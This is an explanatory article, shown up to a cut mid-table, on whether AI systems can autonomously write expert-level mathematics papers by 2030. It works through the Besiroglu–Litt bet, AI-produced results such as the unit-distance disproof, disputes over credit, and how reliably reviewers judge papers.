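# Can AI systems write research papers at expert level on their own by 2030? Criteria, evidence and costs

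## The claim and the 2025 bet that stated it

In automated research, AI systems do a scientist's or mathematician's work from start to finish: they find an answer to an open question, check it and write it up as a paper. They already do parts of this work alongside people. Researchers and others disagree sharply about whether AI systems will soon do all of it, at the level of the best human researchers and at a price that competes with theirs. A bet made in 2025 is one of the more precise statements of the question.

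In March 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI would be able to autonomously produce number theory papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics* (Annals for short), a leading journal, for no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. "Autonomously" meant that people could set the task and supply the computers but could not guide the content of the research. Besiroglu is an AI researcher and a cofounder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models. Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto who works on algebraic geometry and number theory.

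Litt conceded the bet in August 2026, more than three years early. By his own account, no AI had yet written such a paper, but he had come to think that one was close to doing so.

### Papers and referees

Besides stating and proving a new result, a mathematics paper must explain where the problem comes from, credit the earlier work that the proof relies on, and show which ideas are new, so that other mathematicians can check the argument and reuse it. Many complaints about AI-written mathematics concern these additional requirements. In September 2026, twenty-five leading mathematicians signed an open letter about the AI companies' announcements. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they objected that the companies often left no time for "a proper writeup, the isolation of new methods and ideas" or for citing other people's work.

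Henry Yuen, who had spent years on one of the problems that an OpenAI model solved that summer, gave a more specific version of the complaint. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Yuen found that the manuscript covered routine material in detail but introduced the key step, deep in its fourth section, without comment. He presumed that the proof was correct, but he could not see why anyone would have thought to try that approach.

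Journals choose what to publish through peer review. An editor who finds a manuscript promising sends it to referees, specialists in the same area who are usually anonymous to the author. They check the argument, compare the result with earlier work, and advise on whether it matters enough for the journal. The editors then accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. With a long proof this can take a year or more, and referees sometimes miss errors. Most correct papers are not nearly important enough to appear in Annals, which Princeton University and the Institute for Advanced Study publish.

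### Research agents, tokens and Lean

Most systems that attempt such papers are research agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools. The agent proposes a step, runs a search or some code, reads the output and continues, for hours if necessary, until it has results to write up.

Companies charge for using a model by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Customers pay one rate for tokens that go into the model and a higher rate for tokens that come out, including the long reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The total is the inference cost, which covers running a trained model on a task but not training it. If output costs $20 per million tokens, $100,000 buys five billion output tokens.

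OpenAI priced the tokens behind its ten summer results at roughly $2,000, using the rates for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) took that as the price of each result, while thezvi took it as the price of all ten. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without getting a result.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The author states a theorem in Lean's notation and supplies a derivation. Lean accepts the file only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Many of those earlier theorems come from Mathlib, a large shared library of proofs that Lean has already checked. This gives very strong assurance that the argument establishes the claim at the top of the file. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic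 mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained that Lean cannot confirm that this claim correctly states the famous problem. People have to read the statement themselves and make sure that nobody left a step unfinished or added an extra assumption.

A case from November 2026 illustrates how different a formal proof can be from a paper. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper in English, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Within a day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative had run their checks.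 Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, quotes their statement declaring "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

Alpöge did have a machine-written draft in prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he held it back as unreadable. Some mathematicians were unimpressed with the release. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions, including one from Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who called the release "garbled" and thought that an intelligible exposition should have come first. A referee would probably struggle to review it in its present form. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, will not consider one until a qualifying journal has published it and it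 has then survived at least two years of scrutiny.

### Four wordings of one bet

The bet came out of a thread on X that Litt started on 9 March 2025 to make fun of inflated claims about AI. He told the story in an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In the thread, Litt said that models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a wager. Litt added at the time that he thought AI would quite likely have some part in an Annals-level paper by 2030 but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own. They were arguing about whether AI could do without mathematicians, not whether it would be useful to them.

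They settled the terms in public posts, and several versions exist. Besiroglu announced the bet on 10 March 2025 in a post that thezvi reproduces. He then gave fuller terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) on Manifold, a prediction market site where people trade on whether an event will happen. Litt restated the bet in February 2026, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and again in the August interview.

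| | Post of March 2025, in thezvi | Market text, in Besiroglu | Litt in February 2026, in Marginal Revolution | Litt in August 2026, in Be Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Number theory | Number theory | Not stated | Number theory |
| Quality | "Annals-quality" | Level of Annals papers in 2025 | Level of the "best few papers published in 2025" | Level of Annals papers in 2025 |
| Autonomy | Not stated | No detailed guidance on the mathematics | Autonomous | Autonomous |
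| Cost | At most $100,000 of inference per paper | $100,000 of inference per paper | "Comparable cost to human experts" | Not stated |
| Date | In five years | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| Judge | Not stated | Litt | Litt | Litt |

The differences over quality matter most. One commenter under the market estimated that Annals publishes around 40 papers a year, across all fields. If that is about right, "the best few papers" of a year is a harder standard than a typical Annals paper. Litt's February version is easier in another way, because it names no field. A superb AI paper in combinatorics could win the bet for Besiroglu only under that wording. Litt may just have been abbreviating for readers who did not need the details.

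A fixed sum of $100,000 and a cost "comparable to human experts" could give different results if human papers turn out to cost much more or less than that. Litt evidently meant the two to agree, since he has called the sum a rough estimate of what a top mathematician's Annals paper costs. The phrase "no detailed guidance" in the market text doesn't fully settle how much help a person can give. A person can presumably pick the problem, but it is unclear whether they can also suggest a line of attack in vague terms.

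The dates hardly differ, because "by 2030" most naturally means before the end of 2029, and March 2030 adds a few weeks. The market text concerns what the best models are *capable* of in March 2030, so strictly, no AI paper has to have appeared in any journal by then. Where the versions conflict, the market text seems the best guide, since it is the fullest and both men answered questions about it.

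### What the odds imply

Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. Write p for the probability that AI meets the terms in time. Litt gains $250 with probability 1 − p and loses $750 with probability p, so his expected gain in dollars is

250(1 − p) − 750p = 250 − 1000p,

which is zero at p = 0.25. As a matter of money, the bet was good for Litt if he put the chance below 25% and good for Besiroglu if he put it above.

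Besiroglu could expect to gain from the bet without thinking he would probably win. In the March post he gave his median date as "maybe just after 2030", which puts his own p slightly under one half. At exactly one half, his expected gain would have been $250, as much as he had staked. People who cite the bet as a forecast of success by 2030 therefore overstate his confidence. Litt's acceptance of the odds shows at most that he thought the chance was under a quarter, and with sums this small it may not show even that. Besiroglu himself called the bet mostly symbolic.

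### Later clarifications

Traders soon wanted to know what would count, and Besiroglu posted a series of dated updates on the market's page. On 21 March 2025 he specified that the AI must do novel research, so a paper that could merely pass for research would not be enough. Two days later he added that the $100,000 would not be adjusted for inflation.

A trader asked a more important question, whether one paper would be enough. Besiroglu first replied by posting ChatGPT's interpretation of the terms, which annoyed the trader. Litt then said he understood the bet to be about a capability, and therefore about something repeatable. He described it as a proxy for whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in doing research. He made one exception. If an AI autonomously proved the Riemann hypothesis or something of that order before 2030, traders should expect the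 market to resolve in Besiroglu's favour.

Another trader noticed that "repeatable" is ambiguous. It could mean that more than one of a few thousand attempts succeeds, with each attempt within the budget, or that the expected spending per good paper is at most $100,000. Suppose a company makes a thousand attempts at $100,000 each and ten yield a paper of the required quality. Besiroglu would win on the first, more lenient reading but lose on the second, because each good paper would have cost $10 million, a hundred times the limit. Someone in the discussion favoured the stricter reading and suggested asking Besiroglu to confirm it.

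Litt also said he was not sure how to rule if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He hoped the outcome would be clearer than that by 2030. If it was not, he intended to lean towards giving Besiroglu the win.

### The concession

By February 2026 Litt was writing that he now expected to lose the bet. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry, and Litt called this the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself rather than as a sign of things to come. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented ten results that an internal version of its Astra model had produced on long-standing problems, and Litt conceded within days.

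In his post, which thezvi quotes, he wrote, "Strictly speaking it hasn't resolved". He thought nobody had yet seen an Annals-quality number theory paper from an AI. But he conceded that he had been wrong about which capabilities such a paper takes, and said it was "just a matter of time".

Litt explained the error to Be Giant. In 2025 the models already knew the literature better than any person could, and a human with that knowledge would almost certainly do very good mathematics, but the models did not. He inferred that they lacked other abilities, which would be slow to arrive. He now thinks that some of those abilities came much more easily than he had expected, and that others turned out to be unnecessary because a model can make up for a skill it lacks with one in which it far exceeds people. He still thinks that the models lack many of the skills human mathematicians use, and that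 their good work covers a small part of mathematics.

Litt was both a party to the bet and its only judge, so any ruling in his own favour would have been open to some doubt. He ruled against himself years before the deadline, with $750 to lose, which makes his concession more credible than a claim of victory from either side, though it is still a forecast. thezvi went further and wrote that the August results were already well beyond what the bet required, at a much lower cost. That may be fair as a comparison of difficulty, but it does not fit the bet's terms, which required papers in number theory and left the decision to Litt.

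### After August 2026

The Manifold market was still open in April 2026. There is no known record that it has since resolved, or that Litt has said an AI paper met the bar. AI has meanwhile made considerable progress in mathematics.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt. They included several results in number theory, which Litt had found missing in August. The most striking was a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which places certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function on a single line. The new theorem rules them out of a whole strip, where earlier methods could exclude only a region that kept getting thinner. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that for a human the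 result "would be an instant Fields Medal", mathematics' most prestigious prize. He wrote this within a day or so of the release, before any referee could have worked through the paper. The result was also one of the few that took more than one prompt, which weakens the case for autonomy only if the extra prompts contained mathematical hints. Still, Litt's remark that no such paper existed may well be out of date.

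The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks later probably does not meet the exception that Litt wrote into the bet, because the exception was for an autonomous proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, excerpts a letter in which Alpöge says he set Claude to combining two ideas from a simpler setting and then "guided us to the right situation" before Claude pulled ahead of him. By any ordinary reading, that is detailed guidance on the mathematics. Litt did lose a different bet because of the proof, at even odds, on whether anyone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. News reports sometimes make the two bets easy to confuse.

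The strongest AI results to date come close to meeting the terms of the bet but don't clearly meet them, and a verdict depends on how one interprets those terms. *Quality* requires a set of human papers for comparison and some account of what makes a paper as good as those. Someone has to *judge* the papers, and it matters whether other competent judges would agree with Litt. *Autonomy* requires a line between setting a task and helping with it. *Ability* has to mean more than one lucky success, but how much more is open. The *cost* can include or exclude failed attempts, by humans as well as by the AI. The *date* could be when a model first becomes capable of writing such a paper, when the paper appears, or when experts finish checking it.

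## What it means for a paper to match the best of a year

People who compare an AI paper with the best human papers of a year may use any of four standards. Under a *venue* standard, the paper passes if a given journal would accept it. Under a *rank* standard, it passes if it would be among the top k of the N papers published that year in some field or journal. Under an *expert verdict* standard, it passes if a named judge says it matches the year's best. A *later influence* standard looks at the citations and prizes the paper receives and the work that builds on it.

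The bet combines venue, rank and expert judgment as criteria. Its wordings refer to both the level of a journal and the "best few papers" of a year, and Litt decides the outcome.

### How each standard can mislead

Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, online in 2002 and 2003. He never sent it to a journal, so it can't be judged by venue alone. Someone could say whether a journal would have accepted it, but that opinion would count as an expert verdict.

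An AI paper could also fail on venue for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a working group of mathematicians and other scholars, holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. A journal that adopted this principle might reject a paper produced by a model alone, however good the theorem. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how it was produced.

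A paper's rank depends on what else came out that year. So far, the results of 2026 include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, both Millennium Prize Problems, as well as OpenAI's results from May and August. A paper that would have been among the three best of 2025 could easily miss the top three of 2026.

The best-known expert verdict on an AI paper comes from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France and Cambridge. He wrote that if a human had submitted OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture to Annals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". The remark appears in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in which nine mathematicians comment on the result, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* repeats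 it. Gowers opened his comments by saying that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. The recommendation he described was also only a "quick opinion", which is much less than a referee's report. His verdict may well be right, but quoted alone it suggests a closer reading than he claimed to have done.

A paper's influence takes time to show. The unit-distance proof used a weaker version of an argument about towers of number fields by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, which had no known connection to discrete geometry when they wrote it. Measuring the influence of their work in 2025 would have missed what is now its most famous use. Citations can also overstate a paper's mathematical influence. Many people will cite the unit-distance paper as a milestone in AI without using any of its mathematics.

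A paper's influence takes too long to emerge to settle a bet that ends in 2030, and an AI paper may never be submitted to a journal. The remaining test is the judgment of a competent person who has read the paper closely and has a specified set of human papers to compare it with.

### How the bar moves with the reference class

The reference class is that set of human papers, and its size matters. Annals publishes an estimated 40 papers a year, roughly. Suppose for illustration that ten of them are in number theory. "Annals level" in number theory could then mean as good as the weakest of the ten, the middle one, or the best few.

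Now suppose that an AI paper is exactly typical of its reference class, so that a judge who put all the papers in order would be equally likely to place it anywhere. With N human papers in the class, the chance that it lands in the top k is

k / (N + 1).

If "the best few" means the best three, the paper's chance of ranking among them is 3/11, or 27%, against the ten number theory papers. Against all 40 papers in Annals, it is 3/41, or about 7%. Several other general journals have a similar reputation, and if five such journals publish a total of 200 papers, the chance falls to 3/201, or 1.5%. The paper is equally typical of its class in each case, and it would pass on the plain reading of "Annals level".

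Where a field's border is drawn can matter as much as the numbers. The unit-distance problem belongs to discrete geometry, but nearly all the work in the solution is algebraic number theory. Litt evidently did not count the solution as a number theory paper, since he wrote in August that nobody had yet seen an AI produce one at the level of Annals. Another judge might have counted it, and then the argument over whether the bet had resolved would have started in May.

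The comparison year also has to stay fixed, and the market text sets it at 2025. Gowers thinks that people will probably find it very difficult from now on to compete with AI at solving mathematical problems. If he is right, the best papers of 2029 will have relied heavily on AI, and a comparison with them would measure AI partly against itself. The standard would rise as the models improved, so a system could get much better every year without ever meeting it. People's idea of what is impressive also changes. Noga Alon, a Princeton combinatorialist who has solved a few dozen of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

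The level should stay at 2025, but judges still have to assess novelty by what people know when the AI paper appears. Otherwise a model could win by proving last year's theorem again. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic deliberately ran a similar test in August. thezvi quotes his report that within 24 hours Anthropic's model Fable had solved five of OpenAI's ten problems, from a generic prompt and without internet access. The result is evidence of what Fable can do, but nobody would publish the five proofs as new theorems unless their methods were new.

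### What makes a paper good

Mathematicians have written about this question for decades, and they generally treat a proof as only part of what they produce. According to Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the 1982 Fields medallist William Thurston asked in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. A column in The New Indian Express quotes his answer, that the measure of success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, listed many kinds of merit in his 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?*, including solving a hard problem, building a theory and explaining something well, and pointed out that no obvious single scale ranks them. A standard based on rank therefore requires somebody to decide how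 to weigh these merits before "the best three papers of the year" has a definite meaning.

For judging a paper, five components cover most of the ground:

- *Correctness*: the theorem follows from the argument.
- *Novelty*: the result, the method or both are new.
- *Significance*: other mathematicians have reason to care, because the result settles a question they were asking or opens up new ones.
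- *Explanation*: a specialist can follow the proof and see why it works.
- *Fair credit*: the paper tells readers which ideas come from earlier work, and whose they were.

A paper can be correct but uninteresting, such as a computer-checked proof of a theorem nobody cares about, and a brilliant paper can have a gap in its argument. Credit and novelty are more closely connected, because an author can't claim an idea that they correctly attribute to someone else.

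All five appear in some form among the values in the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group writes that proofs should give certainty and help readers understand why a result is true. Results should have authors who take credit and responsibility for them, other people should be able to verify the arguments independently, and mathematicians should evaluate work by "shared standards of depth, difficulty, and significance". The group worries that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before mathematicians can evaluate them. It suggests that journals might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made proofs. This requirement would in effect exclude papers written autonomously, whatever their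 quality.

The open letter of September 2026 is narrower and angrier. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that all 25 signatories have won the Fields Medal. They include Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier. According to Mint, they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that the mass production of true and false statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

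The declaration and the letter are good evidence of what mathematicians value, but weaker evidence of what a top journal accepts. The letter describes the purpose of mathematics as a whole, and a single Annals paper may serve that purpose mainly by proving something hard that others then spend years understanding. Since the bet uses Annals papers as its standard, what matters is how editors and referees weigh a paper's qualities, and they have long accepted papers that are hard to read when the theorem was important enough.

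### The unit-distance disproof

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that the grid gives more pairs if it is shrunk so that a certain longer distance between its points becomes 1.

The reason is easier to see with Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They form a square grid in the plane, and the grid points at distance √m from zero correspond to the ways of writing m as a sum of two squares. There are 8 such points for m = 5, 16 for m = 5 × 13 and 32 for m = 5 × 13 × 17. Multiplying m by a new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of these points, and so roughly doubles the number of pairs of grid points that are √m apart.

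But the primes keep getting larger. In a grid of n points m can be at most about n, which leaves room for only about log n / log log n different primes. That many doublings multiply the number of pairs by about n^(C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the total is

n^(1 + C/log log n).

Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has improved the exponent since.

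OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are sets of n points, with n arbitrarily large, in which at least n^(1+δ) pairs are exactly distance 1 apart. The original proof gave no value for δ.

Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians in Alon and colleagues, explained that Erdős stayed with the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes, while the model fixed the primes and used larger and larger number systems. These systems are number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations, and the size of a field is called its degree. In suitable fields, an ordinary prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors as the degree rises, and these factors replace the extra primes that Erdős used.

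For a field whose size is given by a number f, the streamlined proof in Alon and colleagues produces at most A^f points and at least ½B^f unit distances, where A and B are constants and B is the larger. The exponent therefore settles at or above

log B / log A,

which is greater than 1 and does not shrink as f grows. Two quantities threaten to spoil this. The discriminant measures how thinly the field's own whole numbers are spread, and the class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails in it. If either grew too fast, it would cancel the gain. Work that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 supplies infinite towers of fields in which both stay under control.

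With the simplest choice of constants, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised it to 1.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), as Senger notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026).

### Where the idea came from

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the argument to Golod and Shafarevich, to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who had used small primes and the pigeonhole principle in a similar way for a different purpose. The new step was to let the degree of the field go to infinity in this problem.

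Sawin explained why people would have been slow to try it. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid is to pick one other number field and take more and more points from it. Every field gives the same answer as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters, let alone that one should try an infinite sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He considered letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" and made no progress.

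According to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, a human would have needed to be a good mathematician, spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that nearly everyone believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish. Few people met all these conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard went further and said that the experts in this group would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Nobody can check that claim, and she added that nobody had any particular reason to assemble them.

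### What the mathematicians said of its level

Tsimerman wrote that he would accept the paper "for any journal without hesitation", which is at least as strong as Gowers's remark and comes from someone who works in number theory. Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement. Shankar thought the proof extremely ingenious and "quite well written up". According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, but people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to refine the exposition that Shankar praised.

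Bloom was more reserved. He was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less so when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry. The result showed that number theory had far more to offer the subject than people had suspected, but it introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

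Gowers tried to make this sort of reservation precise. He imagines giving an expert a series of hints and asks how short the series could be. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty of the proof is something like

2^k + t,

because an expert with no hints could in principle try all 2^k possible ones. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit, although it should count for more here because it was so unexpected. Gowers guesses that the whole series for this proof would be fairly short. He thinks that a much longer one would have been necessary for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related distinct distances problem, which introduced several surprising ideas. He admits that he is speculating, and the measure doesn't give an actual number for either proof.

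This suggests that the paper is very strong on significance but less strong on novelty of method. Annals publishes short, clever solutions to famous problems, but Litt pointed out that these have historically been rare and that many people in his area work on long programmes of theory. So the verdicts support the claim that an AI had produced an Annals-level result of the short, clever kind.

OpenAI brought in the people who checked the proof, rather than an editor choosing anonymous referees, and Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia to work at OpenAI. Both facts are reasons for some caution about the praise, but less about the proof's correctness, which later work has supported. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes only two earlier theorems. A separate team's version is more than twice as long and relies on the same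 two theorems.

### What it led to

The most notable successor is *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), by Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov. Any finite set of numbers gives two collections: the sums of two members and the products of two members. The set 1, 2, 3, …, n has few different sums but many products, and the reverse is true of 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that at least one of the two collections is always nearly as large as possible, close to the square of the size of the original set. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers, again from number fields of growing degree, for which both collections are substantially smaller. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

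In July *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reported that an AI agent had also disproved the conjecture. By August OpenAI could list four further papers that followed from the unit-distance result, on subjects as distant as how long a computer takes to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. Steven Senger released a partial attack on the upper bound, which he had left unfinished since 2021, because interest in the problem had suddenly returned.

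That is a lot of follow-up work for ten weeks. It is better evidence of the paper's significance than the praise is, since people don't usually spend weeks extending a method they consider a curiosity. It is weaker evidence of how well the model explained the method, because the later authors also had the simplified human version to work from.

### The ten results of August 2026

Astra found the arguments behind the ten results of 1 August. People prepared the manuscripts with its help, and Astra then wrote formal proofs in Lean. The results range from error-correcting codes to a lattice problem related to cryptography, and three of them give some idea of the level of the work.

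The sphere-packing problem concerns how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions, it is like stacking oranges as densely as possible. The best arrangement is unknown in nearly all higher dimensions, so mathematicians prove upper bounds, which are densities that no arrangement can exceed. The model's proof lowered the best known upper bound for spaces with a very large number of dimensions.

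Another result concerns groups, which are systems of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the symmetries of an object. A group is *sofic* if shufflings of a finite set can imitate it as closely as one likes. More exactly, for any finite part of the group, each element can be assigned a shuffling so that the group's rules hold for all but a tiny fraction of the items in the set, and different elements move almost every item to different places. Every group anyone had managed to check was sofic, but the model constructed one that is not, which answered a central question about whether all groups are sofic.

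The result on quantum parallel repetition is about games in which a referee sends separate questions to two players who cannot communicate. If even the best strategy sometimes loses, the players' chance of winning n copies of the game at once falls as n grows, and the result concerns how fast. For ordinary players, Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the chance falls exponentially. Players who share entangled quantum particles can coordinate in ways that ordinary players cannot, and for them Henry Yuen had proved only a slower, polynomial fall in 2016. The model's theorem gives an exponential fall for all two-player quantum games. For 100 copies, a limit that shrinks like 1/n is still 1%, while one that shrinks like 0.9ⁿ is below 0.003%.

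Specialists were impressed. Litt called the batch "a big deal", according to thezvi, and Yuen wrote that he strongly felt the importance of several of the problems. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology described the argument about groups as "creative and at the same time elementary". Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, objected to the more extravagant claims about its historical importance but agreed that progress was rapid.

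### The dispute over credit

Within days, some of the experts complained. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, and that the manuscript presented this argument as its own. Miller accused OpenAI of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and spoke of research misconduct.

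Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, complained instead about the publicity for the non-sofic group, particularly OpenAI's statement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The result stunned him at first, but when he read it as he would a human's paper, he and his colleagues found that its main step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, the second co-written by Thom. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the manuscript.

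OpenAI changed that statement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards people generally expect of human mathematicians. OpenAI also planned small updates to the paper. The reply, as reported, did not directly address Miller's accusation.

Miller has a strong case that the manuscript lacked a citation it needed. His claim that the omission was deliberate is harder to support, and Fournier-Facio's more charitable account of how the same people handled another of the ten results counts somewhat against it. The sofic case mainly concerns how novel the result was. Human mathematicians often combine recent ideas. Settling a central question by combining two of them is a considerable achievement, but a smaller one than a breakthrough after a decade of stalemate.

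Wood had already raised this issue in May, when she told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the unit-distance paper left out very similar ideas in the literature, and that this would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew of them. In Alon and colleagues, she explained why the usual rule is hard to apply. When a human author fails to cite a related paper, colleagues assume that the author didn't know it. A language model has in some sense read everything, so nobody can tell whether it rediscovered an idea or reused it.

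### Whether a good result in a poor paper passes

Mathematicians have sometimes forgiven papers that were hard to read because the ideas were worth the trouble. Perelman's papers were so terse that other mathematicians spent about three years working out the details, but the International Mathematical Union still offered him a Fields Medal in 2006, which he declined. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three proofs about the equations of fluid flow that he and Alpöge had found with AI models. According to Mint, he called one of the write-ups "AI slop". He apologised for the writing but stood by the mathematics.

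When a journal submission contains an important theorem but also a badly explained step and two missing references, referees usually ask for a revision, and the paper appears some months later. They can't ask an author to revise a trivial theorem into an important one. It therefore seems reasonable to require correctness, novelty and significance from the start, and to judge explanation and credit on the version that would be published. Hiding where the main idea came from is more serious than missing a few references, because a referee who trusts the manuscript will overrate its novelty.

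But the bet is about whether AI can produce such papers, so it matters who does the revising. People helped with the exposition of the unit-distance paper, and outside mathematicians supplied much of the missing history in their own commentary. People also worked with the model to prepare the ten August manuscripts. If experts have to find the sources and explain why the proof works, the AI has produced an Annals-level theorem but only a draft of the paper.

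The missing work may not be very hard for a model to learn. Alon and colleagues thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for a standard bound on class numbers. Tracing where an idea came from is harder, particularly when earlier authors used it for another purpose and in different notation, as Ellenberg and Venkatesh did. But it is more like a literature search, which models already do well, than like discovering a new proof.

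## Who judges the papers, and how far judges agree

Litt alone decides the bet. An AI paper could instead go through a journal's ordinary peer review or be judged by a panel that both sides accept in advance. Experts could compare it with human papers without knowing which is which. A language model could also review it, and some machine learning conferences have begun to try this because human reviewers are scarce.

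| Judge | What the verdict measures | How to game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named expert | That person's view of the paper against others they know | Pick a sympathetic expert, or show them only the best output | One reader's time |
| Ordinary peer review | Whether an editor and a few specialists think the paper good enough for one venue | Submit many papers, or try one journal after another | Unpaid work by referees, and often a year's wait in mathematics |
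| Panel agreed in advance | The average view of several experts on fixed questions | Influence who sits on the panel | Several readers, and negotiation beforehand |
| Blind comparison with human papers | Whether experts rate AI papers as highly as human ones when they can't tell them apart | Choose weak human papers for the comparison | Twice the reading, because the human papers need judges too |
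| Automated reviewer | How closely the paper resembles ones that past reviewers accepted | Rewrite the paper until the score rises | Little beyond the computing |

Blind comparison stops judges from marking a paper up or down because of what they think of AI, but it is the hardest method to arrange in mathematics, because specialists usually know the important papers in their area already. All the methods that use human judges depend on how far experts agree. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, have measured this twice.

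### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee assigned at least three reviewers to each paper and made its own decision. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those results.

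| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
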